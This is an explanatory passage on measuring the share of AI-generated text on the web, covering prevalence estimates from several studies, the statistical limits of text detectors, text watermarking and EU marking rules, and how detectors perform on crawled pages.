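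The open Pangram model scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored the pages containing English, using a pair of language models to measure how predictable the text is. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model rather than applying the formula once. It estimates prevalence and both error rates together, so the prevalence estimate reflects uncertainty about the error rates. The model estimates false-positive rates mainly from the old crawls and allows them to vary with a page's language, length, domain ending and PageRank tier. Its initial estimates of sensitivity come from benchmarks. It allows both false-positive rates and sensitivity to change once after 2021, in case the detectors perform differently on newer pages.

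The result for August 2026 is 23.6% of pages with enough text, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

| Pages | Estimated share with generated or edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-connected tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least-connected tier of domains | 27.5% |

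A curator building an English corpus should expect closer to a third than a quarter of pages in a recent crawl to be AI-generated. The gaps between groups mostly remain when the groups have similar mixes of pages. For example, if every domain ending had the same mix of languages, page lengths and connectivity tiers, the AI-generated share would be 26.4% for .com and 7.5% for .gov. The two least-connected tiers hold about 70% of the pages, mostly from small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, and account for 79% of the increase in the AI-generated share since December 2021.

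The increase has also sped up. Prevalence rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. For English-only pages, it rose by 6.7 points a year in the first period and 10.8 in the second.

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty in the overall estimate. A detector may flag more pages because more are generated or because it is making more mistakes, and researchers cannot assume that any crawl after 2021 is entirely human-written. The team tried 16 other versions of the model. Those that allowed prevalence to change over time and the error rates to shift once gave 22.3% to 24.2%. Without the shift, the estimate was 27.7% and the model fitted the data worse. Holding prevalence constant gave 5.2% and a far worse fit.

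In a smaller pilot, the researchers let the false-positive rate change gradually from crawl to crawl, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. They could not tell from the data whether this version or the one with a single shift was more accurate. The gradual version implied that prevalence had recently been falling, which seems unlikely. Still, the 24% estimate depends on the detector's false-positive rate having stayed fairly stable since 2022.

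Binoculars, the second detector, was barely better than chance on these pages, and it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls. The more likely explanation is that Binoculars misses a lot of recent AI-generated text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that its Binoculars-based method missed every test site made with five of the newest models. Still, the 24% estimate relies mostly on Pangram. The estimate for pages without English is weaker, because only Pangram scored them and its measured sensitivity on non-English text was 36%. This estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions that fitted reasonably well.

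### Why two estimates for English pages disagree

Bestvater and colleagues sampled 490,000 English pages from 49 crawls and found that 10% of those from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used Common Crawl and the open Pangram model, and the month between them accounts for only about one percentage point, so the gap must come mainly from how they chose, prepared and counted the pages.

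Correcting for detector errors explains little of the difference. The 10% figure is the share of pages flagged, before any correction. The detector also flagged about 1% of the pages from 2021 and 2022, which Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* treats as probable errors. With that 1% as the false-positive rate and the open model's 72% sensitivity on an older benchmark, the formula gives a corrected share of about 13%.

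The choice of pages matters much more. The 33% excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while the Pew sample had no minimum. About 58% of captures meet that minimum, so the 33% would fall to about 19% of all English pages if the detector flagged none of the rest. Visokay and colleagues similarly estimate that the open model would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if they skipped text extraction. Pew's 10% is below that range, which leaves 3 to 9 points unexplained, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range "brackets" the Pew figure.

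Part of the remainder may depend on which pages count as English. If the Pew sample includes pages that mix English with another language, the comparable estimate is about 28% rather than 33%, or 16% when spread over all captures.

Text extraction is another likely cause. Visokay's team extracted the main text of each page before scoring it, while Pew Research Center used Common Crawl's plain-text version, which keeps menus, footers and other text around the article. A generated article surrounded by human-written boilerplate could get a lower score than the article alone. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for the open model on real pages.

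The thresholds differ too. The Pew researchers flagged any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cutoff they chose so that the results would resemble those of the commercial Pangram 3.3. With that cutoff, the two models agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages. Most pages get no flag from either model, so the two would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

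Visokay's team set its threshold on benchmark text and does not report the corresponding score, but the old crawls allow an indirect comparison. The model flagged 4.5% of that team's early English-only pages, against about 1% of the Pew pages from 2021 and 2022. Some of this difference arises because the 4.5% is unweighted and the sample included extra pages from well-connected sites, where the rate was highest. Weighting the six tiers by their share of all pages gives roughly 3.2%. Including captures with too little text in the denominator lowers this to 1.9%, still nearly double the Pew rate.

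The Pew procedure therefore seems less likely to flag pages, even when people wrote them. The cause could be the threshold, the surrounding text or both. Finding out would require scoring the same pages with and without extraction at both thresholds.

For a curator, the estimate based on extracted text is more useful, because a training pipeline also extracts the main text and drops pages that have very little. The 10% estimate covers everything the crawler saved in English, and it is probably somewhat low even for that. In both studies, though, generated text is about twice as common on .com as on .org, and its share has risen every year since 2022.

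### New pages contain more of it

A crawl contains pages written over many years, so the AI-generated share of the whole crawl is lower than the share among recently published pages. In the July 2026 crawl, the detector used by Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these dated pages are not a random sample. If they were, the two Pew figures would imply that about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were published after ChatGPT's release.

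Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) reached the same 35% estimate with a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled addresses that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, had first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph of each page's earliest copy. They excluded pages that were not in English or had no paragraph of at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of pages as AI-generated or AI-edited. The researchers did not correct this figure for detector errors, though Pangram made none in their tests on texts longer than 50 words.

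The sample also included only one page per site, so a new one-person business counts as much as a newspaper. The resulting figure is about new websites, while the Pew figure covers individual pages published over more than three and a half years, so the match between the two is partly a coincidence.

The highest estimate is for articles. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get found through search engines and chatbots, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three commercial detectors. Mainly AI-generated articles made up 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

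Correcting for the detectors' error rates lowers the early 2026 estimate only from 49.9% to 49.6%. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average they missed about 1% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. They could miss more in practice, since people use other models and often revise the output. Many articles now combine human and AI work, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out.

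The sample is also limited to pages that their publishers had marked as articles and that Graphite's classifier identified as articles or listicles. Companies publish many such pages to attract search traffic. Even so, half is far below an earlier forecast. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

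The researchers He and Govindan counted whole websites where most of the prose is AI-generated. If 5% of sites were mostly generated, then with a 1% false-positive rate, about one in six flagged sites would be a mistake. To reduce these mistakes, they combined the Binoculars scores of 15 pages from each site so that errors on single pages would average out. This method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites from a 2014 crawl.

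The researchers applied the detector to 117,069 English sites from crawls between 2020 and July 2026 and flagged 7.3%. The flagged share rose from 2.0% of sites that first appeared in late 2022 to 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% of those from 2026. The researchers suspect that the detector is missing text from newer models, and they present their figures as lower bounds. Their tests support this suspicion: the detector flagged none of the 67 sites they made in September 2026 with an updated commercial website builder, although it had caught nearly all those made with the older version. A fall in the flagged share can therefore reflect a less sensitive detector rather than less AI-generated text, and a correction based on an old benchmark would not show which.

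| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, corrected | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
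| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, mostly generated | 2026 | At least 21% |

Graphite finds that the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, but Visokay's team finds that the share of all pages has been rising faster since then. New pages replacing old ones would explain some of this conflict. If a fifth of pages are replaced each year and half of the new ones are AI-generated, a prevalence of 10% would rise to 18%, 24% and 30% over three years, even though the AI-generated share of new pages stayed at half. Prevalence is therefore likely to keep rising for some time, even if publishers have stopped increasing their use of AI.

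But in this example the yearly increase shrinks, from 8 points to 6 and then 5, because the AI-generated share of all pages is catching up with the share of new ones. A plateau in the share of new articles can therefore explain continued growth, but not faster growth. Generated text may be spreading to pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and company home pages, or site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI. The detector may also be labeling more human pages as AI-generated than it used to, in which case some of the acceleration is not real.

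## Why no text detector can be perfect

Every estimate of the prevalence of machine-written text depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Better training can remove some of these mistakes, but not all. If a person and a language model could each have written the same passage, a detector based only on the text will give it the same score either way, so it must sometimes be wrong.

### Overlap and total variation distance

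Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the problem with two imaginary lotteries, one that draws human-written texts and one that draws generated texts. Let h(x) be the probability that the human lottery produces the text *x*, and m(x) the probability that the model's lottery does. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is half the sum of the differences over every possible text:

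TV = ½ Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions over texts is one minus their overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of the two probabilities. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose only four texts are possible:

| Text | Human probability | Model probability | Smaller of the two |
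|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The overlap is 60%, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4. If human and generated texts are equally common, the best rule is to flag any text that the model is more likely than a human to produce, here A and B. This rule catches 80% of generated texts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones, for an average error of 30%. No classifier can have a lower average error on these four texts, even if its designer knows both probability distributions exactly.

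TV is also the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any one set of texts, and this version leads directly to a limit on detectors. The texts that a detector flags form a set. Its sensitivity *s* is the probability that a generated text falls in that set, and its false-positive rate *f* is the probability that a human text does. The gap between them cannot be larger than TV, so

s ≤ f + TV

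The detector in the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, can therefore exist only if TV is at least 0.89. Even an overlap of 12% between human and generated text would rule it out.

The limit is often higher than any detector can reach. In the four-text example, it allows a sensitivity of up to 41% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the best a detector can do at that rate is to flag one in every 20 copies of text A at random, which catches just 2.5% of generated texts. A detector can catch many generated texts at a low false-positive rate only if models often produce text that people almost never write.

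### The limit on AUROC

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They move the threshold from its strictest to its loosest setting and plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

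Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the limit on sensitivity into a limit on AUROC. The curve cannot rise above the line f + TV, or above 1. These two limits cut a triangle with sides of 1 − TV off the top left corner of the plot, and the triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2. What remains is the largest possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

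The table gives this limit for three values of TV. It also shows what the limit on sensitivity would mean for a curator who accepts a 1% false-positive rate and starts with a pool in which 25% of pages are generated.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity | Lowest possible generated share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 21.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 14.2% |
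| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 2.9% |

A detector that reached an AUROC limit of 0.995 would still miss at least 9% of generated pages, though that score looks almost perfect. AUROC averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a curator can tolerate only the lowest few. Sensitivity at a stated false-positive rate is therefore more useful.

### Many pages from one source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan's team that a detector can use many samples from one source to identify AI-generated text when a single sample isn't enough. Their example is a Twitter account, which usually has plenty of posts. A web curator's equivalent is a site with many pages.

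Suppose a stylistic habit appears on 60% of a model's pages and 40% of a person's, and the detector has no other evidence. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and the best guess based on one page is wrong 40% of the time. But 100 independent pages would show the habit about 60 times if a model wrote them and about 40 times if a person did. A detector that guesses "model" whenever the count is above 50 would be wrong less than 3% of the time in either case.

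A general formula gives the smallest possible TV for *n* independent pages:

TV for *n* pages ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

The derivation replaces the smaller of m(x) and h(x) with √(m(x)h(x)), which is never less. The sum of these square roots is therefore at least as large as the overlap. For one page, the sum is at most √(1 − TV²), and for independent pages the sums multiply. With a TV of 0.2 per page, 100 pages together have a TV of at least 1 − 0.96^50, or 0.87. (In the 60/40 example, the true TV is about 0.96.) The best detector's miss rate and false-positive rate then total at most 13%, compared with 80% for a single page. The number of pages needed can grow as 1/TV², so if TV halves as models come to write more like people, a detector may need four times as many pages.

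Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this idea by training a simple classifier on word counts. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. The theory predicts an increase, but this one is suspiciously large. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The researchers built their pairs from a limited set of passages, so the same passages may have appeared in many pairs and made the task easier.

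The argument's weak point is its assumption that samples are independent. Pages on one site usually share a template, a subject and an editor, and often an author or a prompt. Sadasivan and colleagues object that even sentences in the same document are correlated. The standard correction in survey statistics treats *n* pages, any two of which have a correlation of ρ, as equivalent to about n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is only 0.1, 100 pages count as about nine, and no number of pages can count as more than ten. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent samples and likewise found that stronger dependence increases the number of samples needed.

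The argument also assumes that all the pages have the same kind of author. Many sites mix human and generated pages, and many generated pages include passages that read like a person's. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) accounts for this. If a share α of the machine text is human-like, the usable gap shrinks from TV to (1 − α)TV. If half of it is human-like, detection therefore needs about four times as many samples. Averaging over a site still helps in practice, as the website counts in the previous section suggest, but much less than the formula for independent pages implies.

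### How far apart are people and models?

These theorems limit how well a detector can perform at a given total variation distance (TV). They don't give the TV between text from today's models and text from today's writers, which nobody can calculate directly because there are far too many possible texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models come closer to human text. To support this, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group, which left few enough combinations to count. The estimated total variation distance (TV) between human and model text fell as the models got larger. But grouping tokens can hide differences between texts and can't create them, so each estimate is only a minimum, and a small one does not show that the texts are hard to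 tell apart.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, describing detection as a passing phase that will last only until models match human writing closely enough. If TV reached 0, no detector could do better than guessing, but the theorem does not establish whether it will. Pretraining teaches models to predict human text, but developers then train chat models further to answer in a particular manner, which can move their prose away from ordinary web text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions two habits that detection software can pick up: denying one description before offering another, and overusing the word "quietly".

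Test results can also give a lower bound on TV. Since s − f cannot exceed TV, a detector that catches 99% of generated texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones proves that TV is at least 0.97 for those two collections. The three commercial detectors in Graphite's study of online articles did about that well, on average, with articles from three recent models, so current models are still easy to recognize when someone simply asks them for an article. A failed test proves much less, because when a detector misses everything from a new website builder, TV may have fallen or the detector may be out of date.

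TV also depends on which people and models are compared. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and that a model's distribution changes with its version, its prompt and any later revision. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that a detector's designer can query a language model as often as necessary to learn how it writes, but cannot do the same with every possible human writer.

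A detector's overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to its rate for a particular group. Suppose 1% of human pages come from a group whose writing has a total variation distance of only 0.3 from a model's. A detector that catches 90% of the model's text must flag at least 60% of the group's pages, because the detection rate can exceed the group's false-positive rate by at most 0.3. Flagging 60% of those pages adds only 0.6 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so a detector with an overall rate of 1% could be removing most of what the group writes.

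Schnell describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though a model had written some of the words. The detectors relied on how predictable the text was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. The result may not hold for other detectors. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for a graduate admissions exam and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers.

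### Mixed authorship and short text

Many real pages have no single true label for a detector to predict. A person may write an article and have a model correct the grammar, take an outline from a model and write every sentence, or ask for a draft and then rewrite each paragraph. Schnell argues that "AI-written" can refer to who supplied the ideas, the structure, the first draft or the final words, so these are not borderline cases of a single property. Whoever labels the training and test data has to choose a definition, and a detector's error rates depend on that choice.

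Suppose a set of 1,000 pages contains 600 that people wrote alone, 200 that people wrote and a model edited, and 200 that a model wrote, and a detector flags all the model-written pages, half the edited ones and none of those people wrote alone.

| | Edited pages count as generated | Edited pages count as human |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 12.5% |

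The detector flags the same 300 pages in both columns. Which column is right depends on why the curator wants to remove generated text, so a more accurate detector would not settle the question. A curator who wants to keep a model's style and vocabulary out of the corpus should probably count a heavily rewritten page as generated. If the concern is invented facts, a page with human research and machine phrasing may be fine. Two detectors may classify edited pages differently because their training data was labeled differently.

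Short text is hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the label. A person or a model could easily write "Free shipping on all orders", and a single sentence gives a detector few word choices to examine. Adding more text can only raise the total variation distance between human and model text or leave it unchanged, since a detector could always ignore the addition. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of OpenAI's older detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages got longer. Captions, short reviews and product listings are therefore likely to stay hard to classify even if detectors improve.

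### Watermarks raise the distance on purpose

A model's developer can increase TV by building a statistical pattern, called a watermark, into the text. An early scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Sadasivan and colleagues describe, uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists. The model then favors green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of 100 tokens contains about 50 green ones, and 70 or more would occur by chance in only about one text in 25,000. In one test against news articles, the scheme detected 99.8% of marked text at a false-positive rate of 1%, which puts TV at about 0.99 or higher.

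Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to Anthropic, it changes only the source of the randomness used to pick among suitable words. For example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". The watermark replaces the random number that would normally decide between them with a secret key and the few preceding words, so the model picks "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in another. Anyone with the key can check whether a long run of such choices matches it, but to everyone else the choices look as random as before.

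Unlike ordinary detectors, a watermark detector should have a false-positive rate that depends little on who is writing, because a person's word choices match the secret key only by chance, however formal or predictable the prose. Changes in how people write over time should not affect that rate much either.

The watermark depends on the model having a choice of words, so it is weaker in short passages, in factual statements with only one correct wording, and in code. If Claude only corrects someone's punctuation, there may be too few changes to detect. If it translates the whole text, it chooses every word, and the translation carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of a company that uses Claude to clean up or translate its own press releases, which could then carry an AI signature. The mark is evidence that a model chose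 many of the words, but it doesn't show whose ideas they express, so the labeling problem remains.

Rewording weakens a watermark too. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. A publisher could therefore remove the watermark unintentionally through ordinary editing.

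Watermarking also works only if whoever runs the model adds the watermark. Each company has its own key, and Anthropic's key can't identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they can leave the watermark out. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### The legal duty to mark generated text

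Until recently, companies had little reason to add watermarks. In 2024 OpenAI decided not to release a ChatGPT watermark that had been ready for nearly a year. One reason was that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it were watermarked, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that systems already on the EU market had a grace period until December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The law requires marks to be reliable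 only as far as is technically feasible. It also exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input, so a lawfully unmarked page may still contain text that a model revised.

A code of practice on how to comply has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic. According to Search Engine Journal, the code does not require watermarks on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites a co-chair of the drafting process who says that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. At about four characters per token, a page with 500 characters of main text has only about 125 tokens, so some pages long enough for a training corpus are too short for the code to require a watermark.

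Companies have interpreted the duty differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including several from before August. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. According to Rijo, OpenAI let API developers opt in from October and planned to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

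To use these marks, a curator also needs access to the detectors. Anthropic currently offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other groups, as well as to selected companies that must check their own Claude output. The list does not include other developers who want to filter their training data. Even with access, a curator would have to run a separate check for each provider on billions of pages.

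Most of the generated text now on the web also predates the duty to mark it. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* mentions, but Claude and ChatGPT had no such marks while the generated share of the web grew to about a quarter. New crawls will keep collecting these unmarked pages, and curators will still need an ordinary detector to find them.

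## Choosing a detector and testing it on web pages

Most generated pages carry no watermark a curator can check, so detection has to work from the text alone. Supervised classifiers learn from labeled examples of human and generated text, while zero-shot detectors measure how predictable a text is to an existing language model and need no labeled examples. Some detectors of both kinds do very well on clean test passages, but pages from a crawl are harder to classify.

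### Classifiers trained on labeled text

Pangram Labs, which sells a commercial detector, has released two open classifiers under the name EditLens. The larger one is the open Pangram model used for the two prevalence estimates for English pages discussed earlier. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on human texts paired with versions that four newer models had generated or edited.

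The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as generated. The Pew researchers used a cutoff of 0.2, so they counted nearly all of the edited range as a sign of AI. A curator who wants to remove only generated text could use a cutoff near 0.63.

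Such a classifier can learn from vocabulary, among other clues. The same paper reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But a classifier learns the patterns of the models whose text it was trained on. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these detectors often do poorly when the generating model or the subject changes, and that maintaining the training data is expensive.

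### Scores based on predictability

A zero-shot detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model gave each token based on the preceding tokens. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because chat models favor likely words.

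Perplexity also depends on the subject, however. A model asked for a story about a beekeeping astronomer will produce some unlikely words, and a detector that hasn't seen the request may take them as a sign of human writing. Binoculars, the best-known detector of this kind, corrects for this with a second language model. Let p be the first model's probabilities at a given position and q the second's. For a text of *n* tokens,

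log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

where xᵢ is the actual token at position *i* and *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary. Perplexity measures how surprising the actual text is to the first model. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising the second model's predictions would be to it, on average, at the same positions. The Binoculars score is the first logarithm divided by the second.

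A generated text on an ordinary subject might have a log perplexity of 2.4 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.0, for a score of 0.80. A more unusual subject might raise them to 3.2 and 4.0, which leaves the score unchanged. Text sampled at random from the second model's predictions would score about 1 on average, and text made up mostly of the more likely words scores lower.

He and Govindan use 0.902 as the cutoff that best balances false positives and false negatives on single pages. The median page from the website builder Wix scored 0.86 in 2025, below that cutoff. After Wix overhauled its builder in 2026, the median was 0.97, a score that indicates human writing.

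These scores are less informative for phrasing that people and models both use. Guo and colleagues compared human news text with generated continuations. Where the text was least predictable to the scoring model, the model assigned generated tokens 9.7 times the probability of human ones, but where it was most predictable, the ratio was only 1.4. A page full of stock phrases therefore provides less evidence. Famous text can also cause false positives. The detector from He and Govindan flagged a website that hosts the Bible, probably because language models have nearly memorized the text.

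The two kinds of detector also differ on mixed authorship. Visokay and colleagues tested both on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model. The model had typically produced about three-quarters of the tokens. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of these texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. On fully generated English text from the RAID benchmark, the two were almost equal, at 72.0% and 72.7%. A curator who wants to keep edited pages might therefore prefer Binoculars, if it could still recognize text from current models.

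### Commercial detectors on clean passages

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with an open classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 pre-2020 human passages from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Each of four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then generated 1,992 passages of similar content and length.

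A low false-positive rate means little if the detector misses most generated text, and a score of 0.9 may mean different things on different companies' detectors. The researchers therefore suggest setting a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the user will accept. The user adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap, then compares how much generated text each one misses. The table gives the range across the four models for two caps. The other columns give the range across genres or across genres and models, with a separate best threshold for each genre in the first two.

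| Detector | False positives, best thresholds | Misses, best thresholds | Misses with a 0.5% cap | Misses with a 1% cap | Misses after a humanizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 26–77% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | over 99% | over 99% | 15–95% |

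GPTZero looks useless when its false-positive rate is capped at 0.5% and quite good when the cap is 1%. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers could meet the stricter cap only by setting the threshold so high that GPTZero flagged nothing. A curator should therefore check how a detector's scores are distributed before relying on the threshold to control its errors.

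The best-threshold columns somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels, so a curator would need to know a page's genre to choose the right one. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the generated ones. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4.

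A sample of 1,992 is also too small to test the study's strictest cap on the false-positive rate, 0.01%, because a single error is a rate of 0.05%. Even a detector that makes no errors on 1,992 passages could still have a false-positive rate of 0.15%, which would wrongly remove about 1.8 million pages from an average crawl with today's mix of human and generated pages.

For passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human-written ones in any genre and usually missed under 7% of AI-generated ones. Its highest miss rate was 22%, on news passages from Claude Opus 4, but that group seems to have had only nine passages. GPTZero missed as many as 20% of AI-generated restaurant reviews, and OriginalityAI did not score some passages. Errors on such short passages matter less for training data than for social media, since a page with 500 characters of main text has around 80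 English words. The product reviews in the main test were about that long, and Pangram missed at most 0.5% of the AI-generated ones.

The last column shows the results after every generated passage was run through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" tool that rewrites generated text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed more than half of the passages in most groups, but Pangram still caught at least 95% in every group. The test covers only one humanizer, at its default setting.

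### What changes on crawled pages

Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model to allow 1% false positives on a benchmark, but it wrongly flagged far more than 1% of pages from before 2022. Its error rate varies by type of page, and Binoculars has a different pattern of errors on the same pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram: wrongly flagged | Binoculars: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
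| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com, English only | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov, English only | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu, English only | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters, English only | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters, English only | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more, English only | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Best-connected sites, English only | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

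The error rate of Binoculars falls steadily with page length, as expected when a detector has more text to work with, but the open Pangram model makes the most errors on the longest pages. Site templates seem to cause many of Pangram's errors. Such errors can remove most of one site and nothing from the next, whereas random errors at the same 4.5% rate would remove a few pages from every site. A curator may therefore lose the only good source on some subject.

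A page's template may also affect whether the page counts as bilingual, since the language label can come from a menu or footer. A curator would need a much higher threshold or better removal of the surrounding text before using this detector on bilingual pages.

The sensitivity figures need similar care. The open model caught 89.9% of the fully generated English text in all the benchmarks combined, but only 72.5% when the researchers excluded the part drawn from the EditLens collection. Pangram Labs had trained the model on another part of that collection. The passages in the two parts were different, but they came from the same models and the same process, so the benchmark tested how well the classifier had learned that collection. A curator should ask what a detector's developers trained it on before believing a benchmark score.

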